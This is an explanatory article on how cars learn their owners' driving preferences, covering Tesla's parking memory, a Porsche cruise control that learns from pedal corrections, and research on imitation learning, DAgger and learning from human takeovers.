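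The makers were already working on software that would make these modes less necessary. Li Auto had given selected users city navigation that worked without detailed maps at the end of June 2023. That same week it took journalists through 58 junctions in one of the busiest parts of Beijing. By late August, it claimed that these users had the system on for more than 90% of their city driving time, though people who sign up for early software are likely to use it more than most. Huawei, which supplies driving software to carmakers, announced that it would release a system that worked without detailed maps nationwide at the end of the year. Some observers suspected that this would be a commuting mode under another name.

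Makers released navigation assistance of this kind more widely from 2024. An owner who can switch it on in any street has little reason to spend three weeks teaching the car one route. Stored knowledge of a road still has an advantage, as Yang explained in 2023, because a detailed map shows which lane turns left well before the junction, so the car can move over early. Without the map, the car has to identify the lane from what its cameras can see.

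### Tesla remembers the parking space

On 17 June 2026, Musk wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that parking was the main reason for interventions, and that upcoming releases would remember where each owner wants the car to stop at regular destinations, such as home, work or a child's school. Tesla had already listed parking spot selection among upcoming improvements in earlier release notes. Tessie, a site that tracks Tesla software, reproduces those notes on its page *Version 2026.2.9*.

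A month after the post, 赵 found no owners who reported having the new memory in the latest small update. The memory has since begun to ship in two forms.

On 20 October 2026, Tesla began sending out software version 2026.38.5.10, which includes a reduced version of Full Self-Driving for cars with its older HW3 computer. The driver can choose whether the car parks in a car park, on the street or in a driveway, or just pulls over to let people out. According to Tessie's *2026.38.5.10 release notes & statistics*, the car remembers this choice and "preferred parking positions" for each destination. To remember the choice of car park, street or driveway, the car only has to save the driver's setting.

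The other is the parking history in version 15, which comes with a map that shows several parking options. Tesla released this version to a first group of customers on 21 November 2026 and planned a wide release for December. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, fleet trackers at first found it only on American Model Ys with the newer AI4 computer. Tesla's release notes, as Teslarati printed them, have only one line about parking history. Tesla does not explain there how many visits the software needs, or whether a space counts when the owner parked there by hand.

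A parking history records where someone parked but not why. An owner who once parked at the far end of a car park because it was full may not want to walk that far again. If the software gives more weight to spaces the owner has used often, a few such visits will do little harm at the office, but they could make up the whole history of a place the owner rarely visits.

Remembering a parking position may not be enough for some owners. 赵 describes an owner who took over only when reversing into a garage, because the ramp at the entrance was awkward, and who wanted the car to remember how to do it. Musk replied that an upcoming version would bring the feature. However, the release notes describe a feature that remembers where to park, and the owner's difficulty was getting there. A BMW with trained parking would store the manoeuvre itself, provided the slope was not too steep for it.

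Two owners said their cars, running version 15, had tried to park in bays reserved for disabled drivers. Musk has said the driver can tap a point on the screen to send the car there, but a third owner found this worked only after switching Full Self-Driving off. These three accounts come from the first days of the release, and none shows that the parking history caused the problem.

Nedelea reported in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the fleet-trained navigation in version 15 so far covers only the start and end of a trip. Tesla plans to extend it to the whole journey in later releases. A car might therefore have saved its owner's favourite parking space but still approach it through the entrance that most other Teslas use.

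## How does a correction change the car's behaviour at one place?

A car that stores a parking manoeuvre copies what its owner did. Learning from a correction is harder, because a driver who presses the accelerator in a bend has shown only that the car was too slow there. The press usually comes late and is often stronger than necessary. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes how a car could learn from such corrections, using a method that a group at Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology developed and tested in a driving simulator. Robin Schwager gives more detail in his doctoral thesis, *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback* (2026).

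### Why drivers correct a cruise control

The group started from a cruise control that Porsche already sells. It controls only speed, which makes it a Level 1 system. It takes speed limits and the shape of the road from a map, checks the limits with a camera, and plans a speed for the road ahead that never exceeds the limit. Before a lower limit, it brakes so that the car reaches the new speed at the sign. It accelerates for a higher limit only after passing the sign. It also slows down for bends and roundabouts and follows a slower car, but the driver has to brake for red lights and give way to other traffic. The production version does not store corrections, so a driver who finds it too slow in a certain bend must press the accelerator there every time.

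*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) examined why drivers intervene. Porsche employees commuted for a week in a company Cayenne or 911 and recorded a spoken explanation on a phone after each intervention. The usable recordings came from 17 drivers and covered 4,334 km and 3,335 interventions, or one every 1.7 minutes on average.

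With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of the interventions were made out of personal preference, such as wanting to go faster on a straight road or through a roundabout. Another 27.7% dealt with traffic situations the system was not built for, 12.3% corrected a wrong speed limit or a mistake about the car ahead, and 2.3% were accidental. Drivers who intervened more often were also less satisfied with the system, but with only 17 drivers this is weak evidence about the cause.

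### The same driver in different curves

Schwager used the same recordings to check whether raising the car's cornering speed everywhere would suit a driver who likes to take curves faster. He counted how often each driver intervened when it was possible to do so, leaving out the times when a slower car was in front. None of the 17 drivers made the same kind of correction on 80% or more of their passes through curves. Drivers were most consistent at roundabouts, where four of them made the same kind of correction on at least 90% of passes.

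He then looked separately at each place a driver had passed at least three times. He called the driver consistent there if they sped up, or slowed down, on at least two thirds of the passes. If they did so on a quarter of the passes or fewer, he concluded that the car needed no adjustment there.

| Type of place | Places, counted per driver | Consistently corrected | Sometimes corrected | Rarely or never corrected |
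|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 485 | 33.4% | 11.8% | 54.9% |
| Limit goes up | 217 | 23.0% | 12.0% | 65.0% |
| Limit goes down | 181 | 18.8% | 8.8% | 72.4% |
| Roundabout | 71 | 70.4% | 16.9% | 12.7% |
| Curve | 138 | 18.1% | 10.9% | 71.0% |
| Turn | 93 | 26.9% | 11.8% | 61.3% |
| All | 1,185 | 29.2% | 11.6% | 59.2% |

A typical driver presses the accelerator in the same few bends every morning and accepts the car's speed in the others. Drivers made 1,500 preference corrections at 1,185 places, and 84% of those corrections were at places that the driver corrected consistently. Schwager takes 84% as the largest share of corrections that learning by place could spare drivers. An earlier paper, *Adjustment of an Assisted Driving Function Based on Driver-Initiated Takeovers* (Schwager, Svaral and colleagues, 2024), put the share of places that were consistently corrected at 24.9%.

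Two passes out of three is a lenient standard for consistency. Drivers sped up on 15.9% of all passes through curves. If they had done so at random, about 7% of the curves with three passes would have counted as consistent. The measured 18.1% is well above that, though part of the difference must come from drivers who are generally faster in curves. Place seems to matter, but some individual places are probably misclassified.

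### From a pedal press to a new speed

The method stores a speed profile, a planned speed for every point on the route, and changes it where the driver intervened. In an invented example, the limit drops from 100 to 70 km/h at a sign 1,150 m into the route. The cruise control holds 100 km/h up to the 1,000 m point, then slows the car by 2 km/h every 10 m. The driver thinks this is too early and presses the accelerator at 1,050 m, when the car is down to 90 km/h. The car reaches 93 km/h at 1,080 m and has slowed to 90 km/h again when the driver lets go at 1,110 m.

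The driver reacted late, since by 1,050 m the braking they disliked had been going on for 50 m. If the software changed the profile only from there on, the car would brake too early again the next day. It therefore stretches the correction backwards along the road. A point recorded at distance d moves to

d′ = d − α × (dₙ − d),

where dₙ is the point at which the driver let go and α is 0.5. The end of the correction stays where it was, and the start moves back by half the correction's length, here 30 m. The start can move back by at most three seconds of driving, so that a long press does not overwrite too much of the old profile. Near sharp bends, the software stretches less, because it could otherwise erase braking that the car needs. The idea that the moments before a takeover are already bad driving comes from Expert Intervention Learning, a method for training robots.

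Moving the correction creates a jump in speed. At 1,020 m the car was doing 96 km/h, but the stretched correction begins at 90. The software adds the missing 6 km/h at the start and fades the addition out towards the end:

v′ = v + Δv × (1 − (d′ − d′₀) / (dₙ − d′₀)),

where d′₀ is the new starting point and Δv is the jump. Next, it averages the result with the old profile, because drivers tend to overreact. Schwager noticed in the road recordings that annoyed drivers pressed the pedals considerably harder than they needed to. The rule is

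new speed = (old speed + v′) / 2.

| Part of the correction | Recorded at | Recorded speed | Moved to | Speed without the jump (v′) | Old profile there | New profile there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,050 m | 90 km/h | 1,020 m | 96 km/h | 96 km/h | 96 km/h |
| Middle | 1,080 m | 93 km/h | 1,065 m | 96 km/h | 87 km/h | 91.5 km/h |
| End | 1,110 m | 90 km/h | 1,110 m | 90 km/h | 78 km/h | 84 km/h |

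Finally, a filter smooths the profile by fitting short curves through neighbouring points. On the next drive the car starts slowing at about the same place as before, but more gently.

The averaging continues after the driver lets go, until the car returns to its planned speed. If the car in the example is still doing 80 km/h at the sign, the new profile sets a speed of 75 km/h there, which is 5 km/h over the limit.

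Nobody can calculate the correct profile from a pedal press, so Schwager tuned the method by eye. He collected typical interventions, looked at the profiles the software made from them, and adjusted the method until all the profiles seemed reasonable. The factor of 0.5 comes from this process.

### Repeating the drive

After each drive, the software replaces the old profile with the new one, and the driver can correct it again. Suppose that the profile at some point is 60 km/h and the driver demonstrates 72 every time. The profile rises to 66, then 69, then 70.5. If b is the car's speed and t the speed the driver demonstrates, the gap after an update is

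t − (b + t) / 2 = (t − b) / 2,

so each drive halves it. After n drives the original gap of 12 km/h has shrunk to 12/2ⁿ, which is less than 1 km/h after four. (This leaves out the smoothing.)

Averaging works best for a driver who exaggerates the change they want by a factor of two. If the car drives at 60 km/h and the driver wants 66 but presses until it reaches 72, the first update gives 66. A driver who demonstrates exactly the speed they want has to do so repeatedly, and may stop once the remaining difference is too small to bother with. One participant in the simulator test pressed the accelerator on every drive wherever the speed limit went up, but made no corrections elsewhere after the first update.

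Drivers can also change the set speed with a lever. The software adopts these changes in full, since drivers rarely exaggerate them. It combines lever clicks less than two seconds apart into one change. If the driver changes the set speed within four seconds of entering a new speed-limit zone, the software applies the change from the start of that zone.

### The simulator test

Schwager and colleagues tested the method on 43 people who regularly used driver assistance. Each person sat in a simulator, a car cockpit on a moving platform surrounded by screens, and drove a 4.5 km country road in about three and a half minutes. A steering assistant kept the car in its lane. The road had no other traffic, so the researchers could treat every intervention as a sign of the driver's preference.

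After two practice drives, the participants made two drives with the ordinary cruise control, correcting it as they liked, and a third in which they did not intervene. They then filled in a questionnaire and repeated the procedure with the learning version, which had already learned from their second drive with the ordinary version. They knew that the systems adapted to them in some way, but not how the two differed.

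| Average over 43 participants | Ordinary version | Learning version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the system (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with its speeds (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time under any intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Time with a pedal pressed | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Time with a changed set speed | 39.76% | 12.42% |

All these differences are statistically significant. Thirty-four participants gave the learning version a higher satisfaction score, three gave it the same score and six gave it a lower one.

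Time under intervention was more than half of each drive with the ordinary version, but this overstates how long the participants spent correcting it. A driver who raises the set speed with one flick of the lever counts as intervening until the next speed limit, which may be a minute later. The learning version remembers the change, so only new changes count as interventions. The time with a pedal pressed is a closer measure of the participants' effort, and it fell by a little under half with the learning version.

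Everyone drove the ordinary version first, because the learning version needed their corrections to learn from. By the time they rated the learning version, they had practised more, and this alone may have made them happier with it. A second group that drove the ordinary version in both halves would have shown how large this effect was. But practice probably does not explain the drop in interventions. With both versions, participants intervened slightly more on the second drive than on the first, apparently because some spent the first drive watching what the car did.

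Because of that increase, the test also provides no evidence that interventions fall towards zero. Each participant could intervene in only two drives with the learning version. According to the thesis, all of them were Porsche employees, who may judge a Porsche prototype more favourably than customers would. Schwager and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real road, where the light, the traffic and how rushed the driver is vary from day to day.

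The link between interventions and satisfaction was weaker here than in the road study. Participants who intervened less tended to be more satisfied, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Their comments suggest what else influenced their opinion.

### Accidental presses and unexplained speeds

The software learned from every intervention, including accidental ones. Drivers who intervened by accident found it difficult and irritating to overwrite what the car had learned. The averaging rule helps explain why. If a driver brakes by mistake from 80 to 60 km/h, the new profile is 70. Demonstrating 80 on the next drive raises it only to 75, and doing so again raises it to 77.5. A single mistake can take three or four drives to undo. The drivers in the road study made 77 accidental interventions in 165 commutes, almost one every two drives.

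The most common complaint, raised by twelve participants, was that the display did not explain the car's behaviour. It could show a speed limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of something it had learned on an earlier drive. Eight participants wanted an icon or a short text giving the reason. Several said the lack of explanation was their main reason for preferring the ordinary version overall, even though they liked the learned speeds better. Schwager and colleagues want makers to tell customers explicitly that the car learns from their interventions, since people may feel unsafe in a car whose behaviour they do not understand.

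Telling the driver does not settle whether the car should learn to break the speed limit. In the road study, 15 of the 17 drivers raised the set speed above the legal limit at least once, and more than a fifth of all interventions were meant to make the car exceed the limit on a straight road. Eleven participants in the simulator complained that the ordinary version kept too rigidly to the limit and changed speed too abruptly at the signs. A car that learns faithfully from such drivers will speed on later drives without anyone pressing a pedal. This may satisfy the driver, but the car no longer does what Porsche specified or what the law requires.

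Five participants found the learned driving too jerky. The recordings showed that their own corrections were abrupt and inconsistent. Some of them braked where they had accelerated on an earlier drive. The thesis suggests limiting how much one update can change the profile, or calculating the profile from several drives.

### Deciding which corrections to learn

Schwager's design for a real car includes two filters that the simulator test left out.

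The first is a program that infers the reason for each intervention from the car's data, such as its speed, the pedals and the distance to the next roundabout. He trained it on the interventions that the 17 commuters had explained. It scores 92.1 out of 100 at separating preferences worth learning from all other interventions, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. It has particular trouble with braking. When drivers slowed before a turn because they preferred a lower speed, the program failed to class 46% of the cases as preferences. It also wrongly classed 35% of interventions made to overtake as preferences. Its data include the car ahead but not oncoming or crossing traffic, and without that information even a person looking at the recordings can hardly tell why someone braked at a junction.

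With the second filter, the car changes its profile at a place only if the driver has made the same correction there on most of several passes. This should remove nearly all accidental presses, because few people slip at the same spot on two passes out of three. The filter is important because Schwager left accidental interventions out of the program's training data. It also slows learning, since the car needs at least three passes instead of one. Schwager recommends more passes and a stricter threshold for customers' cars.

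Repetition does not help when the program makes the same mistake every day, and a commuter's days are very similar. Someone who overtakes the same slow bus on the same straight every morning will accelerate there consistently. If the program takes this for a preference, the car may learn to speed up there even when the road is empty. No one has yet tried the two filters together on drivers.

### Corrections that do not belong to a place

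Some preferences concern other traffic, whose position changes from one drive to the next. *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes a cruise control that learns how much distance a driver likes to keep from the car in front. The system adjusts the gap during the drive, and a server later retrains its model on recordings of the driver's takeovers. In simulator experiments with human drivers, the system reduced interventions by up to 62.8%.

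*Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (Xu, Adouane and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to overtaking on motorways. Its software sorts a driver's pedal presses into a few typical patterns of acceleration. It then uses the conditions just before a manoeuvre to predict which pattern the driver will want, and refines that pattern to fit.

These systems should be able to apply what they learn to a road the car has never driven, whereas a stored speed profile is useful only on its own route. The Porsche group chose to learn speeds for specific places because only about 1% of the interventions in its road study concerned how the car followed another car. But the group had deliberately picked drivers with rural commutes, and it did not count changes to the gap setting. The proportions could be very different on a crowded motorway.

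### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Most earlier attempts to personalise a car's driving recorded how its owner drove by hand and copied it. This makes sense only if people want to be driven the way they drive, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues recorded people's driving in a simulator and on another day let them experience four driving styles, including their own. The participants tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They also preferred the style they thought was theirs, but they were mostly wrong about which one it was. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study of how cars position themselves in the lane, also found that only some people wanted their own style. Most preferred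 a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic.

Other experiments gave the opposite result. Schwager reviews one by Ma and Zhang in which drivers trusted the car more and took over less often when its style, aggressive or defensive, matched their own. In another, by Vasile and colleagues, aggressive drivers found a defensive car uncomfortable on real German motorways.

The experiments differ so much that their results may not conflict. Vasile's participants judged the car from the passenger seat, and those in a study whose results favoured defensive driving sat in the back. Some researchers tested only overtaking or only junctions. In Schwager's review, only the study by de Gelder and colleagues kept people in the driver's seat of a real car, and most of them wanted a style close to their own but slightly more cautious. That is probably the best summary of the evidence, though it covers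 only how a car approaches a slower one ahead.

Learning from corrections avoids part of this problem because the driver responds to what the car is doing and does not have to show how they would drive without it. But the corrections still depend on how the car drives before it is corrected. In a simulator study by Lee and colleagues, drivers intervened about equally often whether the car was cautious or aggressive, but they pressed the accelerator more in the cautious car and the brake more in the aggressive one. Porsche's cruise control starts out cautious, and its drivers mostly asked for more speed, as the simulator result would suggest.

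## How does a driving policy learn from trials and takeovers?

Porsche's prototype stores each correction in a speed profile for one route and does not change the rest of its software. A correction can only help on other roads if it changes the driving policy. In most recent research the policy is a neural network, and training changes the numbers inside it. Researchers have trained such networks by having them copy recorded driving, learn from a person who takes over when they drive badly, and learn by trial and error.

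### Copying recorded driving

In *imitation learning*, engineers train a driving policy to do what human drivers did in recorded situations. The plainest version, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, which means fitting a function to examples with known answers. Each example pairs what the car sensed at one moment, such as a camera image, with what the driver did at that moment. Training adjusts the network F to make this sum as small as possible:

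total error = Σ ℓ(F(oᵢ), aᵢ),

where oᵢ is what the car sensed, aᵢ is the driver's action, and ℓ measures how far the network's action is from the driver's. It is often the squared difference. If the driver steered 4° left and the network would steer 1° left, the example adds 9 to the sum.

The method goes back to Pomerleau's ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network, 1989), which turned camera images into steering. Pomerleau noticed that at a fork in the road the network might produce two very different directions and swing between them. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues quote him in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) and explain that drivers who see the same fork steer differently depending on where they are going. A network that outputs a single angle can do even worse. If half the drivers steer 20° left and half 20° right, the angle with the smallest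 squared error is 0°, which points the car at the divider.

Codevilla and colleagues gave the network a command as well as the image, such as "turn right at the next intersection". Adding commands raised the share of trips that reached their destination from 20% to 88% in the training town of the driving simulator CARLA. Much of that gain is unsurprising, since a network without commands had no information about the destination.

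### Why small errors compound

The human's steering determines what the camera sees on a recorded drive, but once the network drives, what the camera sees depends on the network's own steering. Suppose that every recorded drive stays within 30 cm of the middle of the lane. If the car starts in the middle and the network lets it point 1° to one side at 72 km/h, it is 35 cm off a second later. No recording shows the road from there, so the network has to extrapolate, and a steering error takes the car further out. Engineers call this difference between the training data and the situations a system meets in use *distribution shift*.

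Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Divide a trip into T decisions, and let ε be the chance that the network makes a mistake in a situation a human driver would have got into. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular decision is then at most ε. In the worst case the car never returns to a familiar situation, and every later decision is wrong too. A first mistake at decision 1 costs T wrong decisions, one at decision 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong decisions is therefore at most

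ε × (T + (T − 1) + ... + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2,

which is never more than T²ε, the limit that Ross and colleagues state. If the car could always recover from a mistake at a small fixed cost, the total would grow only in proportion to Tε.

With an error rate of 0.01 and a trip of 100 decisions, T²ε is 100 and Tε is 1. The first figure is an upper bound that guarantees nothing, because the trip has only 100 decisions to get wrong. Even a car that got every decision wrong after its first mistake would make about 37 wrong decisions on average. A decision counts as wrong here if it differs from the human's, so a wrong decision may be harmless.

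Doubling the length of the trip doubles the limit Tε but quadruples the limit T²ε. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, notes that a policy making 20 decisions a second makes 1,200 in a minute. To keep T²ε below one mistake over that minute, the error rate must be under one in 1.4 million, while keeping Tε below one mistake requires only a rate under one in 1,200.

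Ross and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. They trained a simple steering program on laps driven by a person and counted how often the kart fell off. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls. The person's laps were all much alike and hardly ever showed how to get back from the edge.

But plain copying can work much better than the worst case. Kieto trained a network on about 3.3 hours of driving by CARLA's autopilot and reports, as an observation rather than a measurement, that it then drove for hours without a collision, on training routes and on others. There was no other traffic, and the simulator gave the network the path of the lane ahead, calculated from the car's exact position. Each recording also began with the car slightly off centre and turned by up to 3°, so the data contained some small recoveries.

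Engineers can deliberately add recoveries to the training data. During part of the recording, Codevilla and colleagues had software nudge the steering so that the vehicle drifted, and they trained the network on the driver's response but not on the nudge. In the simulator this took only 12 minutes out of two hours, though the driver found it exhausting. They also tested the method on a physical one-fifth-scale truck, on a residential route with 14 junctions. With the drift recordings, a person had to intervene an average of 0.67 times per run over three runs, compared with 8.67 times without them.

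### DAgger

Nudging the steering works only if the engineers guess which mistakes the network will make. Ross and colleagues let the network make its own. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works like this:

1. A person drives, and the software trains a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy drives, and the software records the situations it gets into.
3. The person gives the correct action for each of those situations.
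4. The software adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

Early policies are poor and may often lead the car into situations that a better policy would never reach. In step 2, the software can therefore choose randomly between the person's action and the policy's at each decision. The probability of choosing the person's action decreases from round to round.

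In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes the policies from successive rounds at random, still produced about two falls a lap after 20 rounds.

DAgger's guarantee is that the extra cost of letting the policy drive is at most

u × T × ε + a constant.

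Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the trip if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can steer back into the lane within a few moments, u is small however long the trip is. If one wrong action can put the car in a ditch for the rest of the trip, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

ε is also now the error of the best available policy over all the situations collected in training, including the awkward ones, so it may well be higher than the error on tidy human driving. The proof requires more rounds for longer trips and a bowl-shaped error function with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have. The figure of 1 for a trip of 100 decisions assumes that u is 1 and ε is still 0.01, and it leaves out a constant that could be larger than 1.

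### Letting the driver decide when to take over

Step 3 is hard for a person. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by watching how the car responds and adjusting. When turning the wheel has no effect, the driver has no response to adjust to. If the software switches between the driver's actions and its own, the car seems to react late, and drivers tend to overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when an aircraft's controls lag. The software then trains on steering that the same person would not produce with full control of the car.

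In HG-DAgger (HG stands for "human-gated"), the policy drives until the person decides it is getting into trouble. The person takes over, drives back to a safe position and returns control. The software adds only these stretches of human driving to its training examples. A driver supervising a Level 2 car takes over in much the same way. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable wherever people cannot recognise danger and react in time.

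The test used a real MG car, supplied by the Chinese carmaker SAIC, but the two-lane road and the stationary cars on it were simulated. A safety driver sat at the normal controls, while a second person watched the simulated road and drove with a separate wheel and pedals. The policy received seven numbers, such as the car's speed and its distance from the next obstacle in each lane, but no camera images. All three policies in the comparison started from 10,000 recorded human actions and then had five more rounds of training, with up to 2,000 new actions per round. The table gives the results on five arrangements of obstacles.

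| How the policy learned | Collisions | Times it left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are tiny. The rates Kelly and colleagues give imply that the first two policies drove about a kilometre each. A policy that left the road twice per kilometre on average would still have a 14% chance of completing one kilometre without leaving it. Kelly and colleagues say the data are too limited for firm conclusions. They had more data from simulation, where HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger. DAgger got worse in the later rounds, when the person had less control, and Kelly and colleagues suspect this was because the apparent lag made the person steer worse.

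Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to estimate where the policy is unsafe. Their policy is a group of networks, and the software measures how much the networks' outputs differ. It records this difference at each takeover and averages the last quarter of the values to get a warning threshold. In simulation, the policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started above the threshold as when it started below it. A car could use such a threshold to hand over control before the driver notices a problem, but they left that for later work.

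### The moments before a takeover

HG-DAgger trains the policy on what the person did after taking over, but not on what the policy did to make the takeover necessary. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with Expert Intervention Learning, from which Schwager took the idea of extending a correction backwards. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes how the method works.

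Suppose a policy has been driving for 30 seconds when the driver takes over, and the driver hands back control at 34 seconds. If the engineers have chosen a two-second window before the takeover, the software labels the policy's actions between 28 and 30 seconds as bad. It treats the earlier actions as acceptable, because the driver did not intervene, and trains the policy to repeat them. It also trains the policy to copy the driver's actions from 30 to 34 seconds. The software scores every possible action and the car takes the one with the highest score, so training lowers the scores of the bad actions until the car avoids them.

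Peng and colleagues object that the engineers must tune the window carefully, because the policy learns to repeat the start of its own swerve if the window is too short, and training penalises good driving if it is too long. A nervous driver and a slow one would need different windows. The original test was also simple. A small racing robot had to get round a rectangular track without hitting anything, and it received its position and speed directly instead of working them out from images.

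### A car that learned a road by trial

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues at Wayve, then a British startup, taught a car to follow a lane without showing it any human driving. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and a run ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward was in effect the distance the car covered before the takeover.

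The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle, with one camera at the front of the roof. The network took in the image, the speed and the steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed. It had four image-processing layers, followed by layers of eight units each. NVIDIA's *Teaching a Self-Driving Car to Follow a Lane in Under 20 Minutes* (2018) gives its size as 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 1.36 million in Kieto's network.

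One part of the network, the actor, chooses the action. Another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. Training pushes the critic's estimates towards the rule

value now = reward now + 0.9 × value at the next step,

with a value of zero after a takeover. If the car earns a reward of 1 at every step and no takeover is coming, the value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Five steps before a takeover, it is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1. One step before, it is 1. The critic thus learns to give low values to situations that lead to a takeover, and nobody has to choose a window. The actor then shifts towards actions that the critic values more.

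To discover better actions, the car also has to try ones its current policy wouldn't choose, so the software added random disturbances to the actor's choices. Kendall and colleagues made these disturbances change gradually so the safety driver could anticipate them. After each takeover, the driver took about 10 seconds to return the car to the middle of the lane, while the onboard computer trained the network for about 25 seconds. If a run had ended for some other reason, such as another driver wanting to use the road, the safety driver could delete it.

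Kendall and colleagues ran the experiment on 250 m of private road. A run also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. They trained one version on the raw images. For another, they added a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. This network began learning to compress images from five runs of random driving.

| Policy | Training runs | Distance in training | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
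|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 minutes | 0 |

Driving straight ahead required 11 takeovers, so the road did need steering. Learning to follow it in 15 minutes, from only a camera and a driver's takeovers, is impressive. However, Kendall and colleagues report only the best result for each version.

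They also report no test on a second road, so the experiment cannot show whether the car had learned to follow lanes in general or only this one. There is slight evidence that it did more than memorise the road. The better version drove 195.5 m in training, and if that figure includes all its training runs, at least 54 m of the road was new to it in the test. But the new stretch probably looked much like the rest. The test included no junctions, other traffic or normal road speeds.

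Kendall and colleagues expected the method to become harder to use as the car improved. A car that needs a takeover every 20 m provides 50 of them to learn from in a kilometre, but one that needs a takeover every 100 km has to drive 5,000 km to provide as many. The reward also doesn't account for where the passenger wants to go, and a later section discusses its other flaws. For city driving, Wayve turned to imitation. According to the thesis *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), the company showed a year later that a policy could drive on complex urban streets by copying expert drivers and using a route map.

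### Robots trained in fifteen minutes

Peng and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called PVP4Real and tested it on two physical robots, a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot. A person watches the robot and takes over with a joystick. During a takeover, the software trains a critic to give the person's action a value of 1 and the action the robot would have taken a value of −1. It spreads these values to earlier steps with the same kind of rule that Wayve used, but without a reward. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly, and an imitation term keeps it close to what the person did.

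Each robot trained for 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervised driving and under 15 minutes in all. In one task, the delivery robot had to drive down a 20 m corridor using only camera and depth images. The table compares this robot with one that had copied the same amount of human driving. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

| Task in the corridor | Copying only | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
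| Drive straight | 25% | 100% |
| Pass a fixed obstacle | 50% | 85% |
| Pass a moving person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop for someone who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

In the other task, the robots followed a person across an empty car park. The four-legged robot succeeded in all 20 trials in which the person turned sharply and walked off to the side, something it had never seen in training. The copying robot, which had no examples of how to find someone who had left its view, lost the person every time.

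Learning from takeovers clearly did better in the comparison, but the results fall far short of what a road vehicle needs. The delivery robot failed at fixed obstacles in three of 20 trials. Even 20 successes in 20 trials would not rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

### Learning from a predicted mistake

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), from the same group, deals with the moments after a takeover, whereas Expert Intervention Learning deals with those before it. The software predicts where the car will be over the next second if it keeps doing what the policy proposes, and draws this path on the supervisor's screen. If the path leads to a crash, the supervisor takes over before the car gets there.

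This is safer, but it means that the car never reaches the dangerous positions and so collects no examples from them. The software fills the gap with the predicted positions. It assumes that in each of the next few, the supervisor would also prefer the action they have just taken (a⁺) to the one the policy proposed (a⁻). For every such position it adds this term to the training error:

−log σ(β × (log π(a⁺) − log π(a⁻))),

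where π is the probability that the policy gives to an action, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The term shrinks as the policy makes the supervisor's action more probable relative to its own. The policy also copies the supervisor's actual driving in the usual way.

The assumption is less likely to hold the further ahead the software applies it. A hard left turn that avoids a parked car now may put the vehicle in the opposite lane if the software makes it half a second later. In the experiments, the method learned fastest when the software looked four steps (0.4 seconds) ahead, and did worse with much longer horizons.

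Cai and colleagues compared the methods by having real people supervise a simulated car in heavy traffic. Each method except plain copying had 10,000 steps of driving in total, and the tests used roads not used in training.

| Method | Steps driven by the person | Trips completed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 20,000 | 0% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |
| PVP, the forerunner of PVP4Real | 4,900 | 46% |
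| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| Human driver, for comparison | | 95% |

Training took 12 minutes in total. The 1% result for Expert Intervention Learning is probably due more to the short training than to the method, which made progress in an earlier simulation by Peng and colleagues that ran for 40,000 steps. A car that fails to complete a quarter of its trips still needs a supervisor on every trip.

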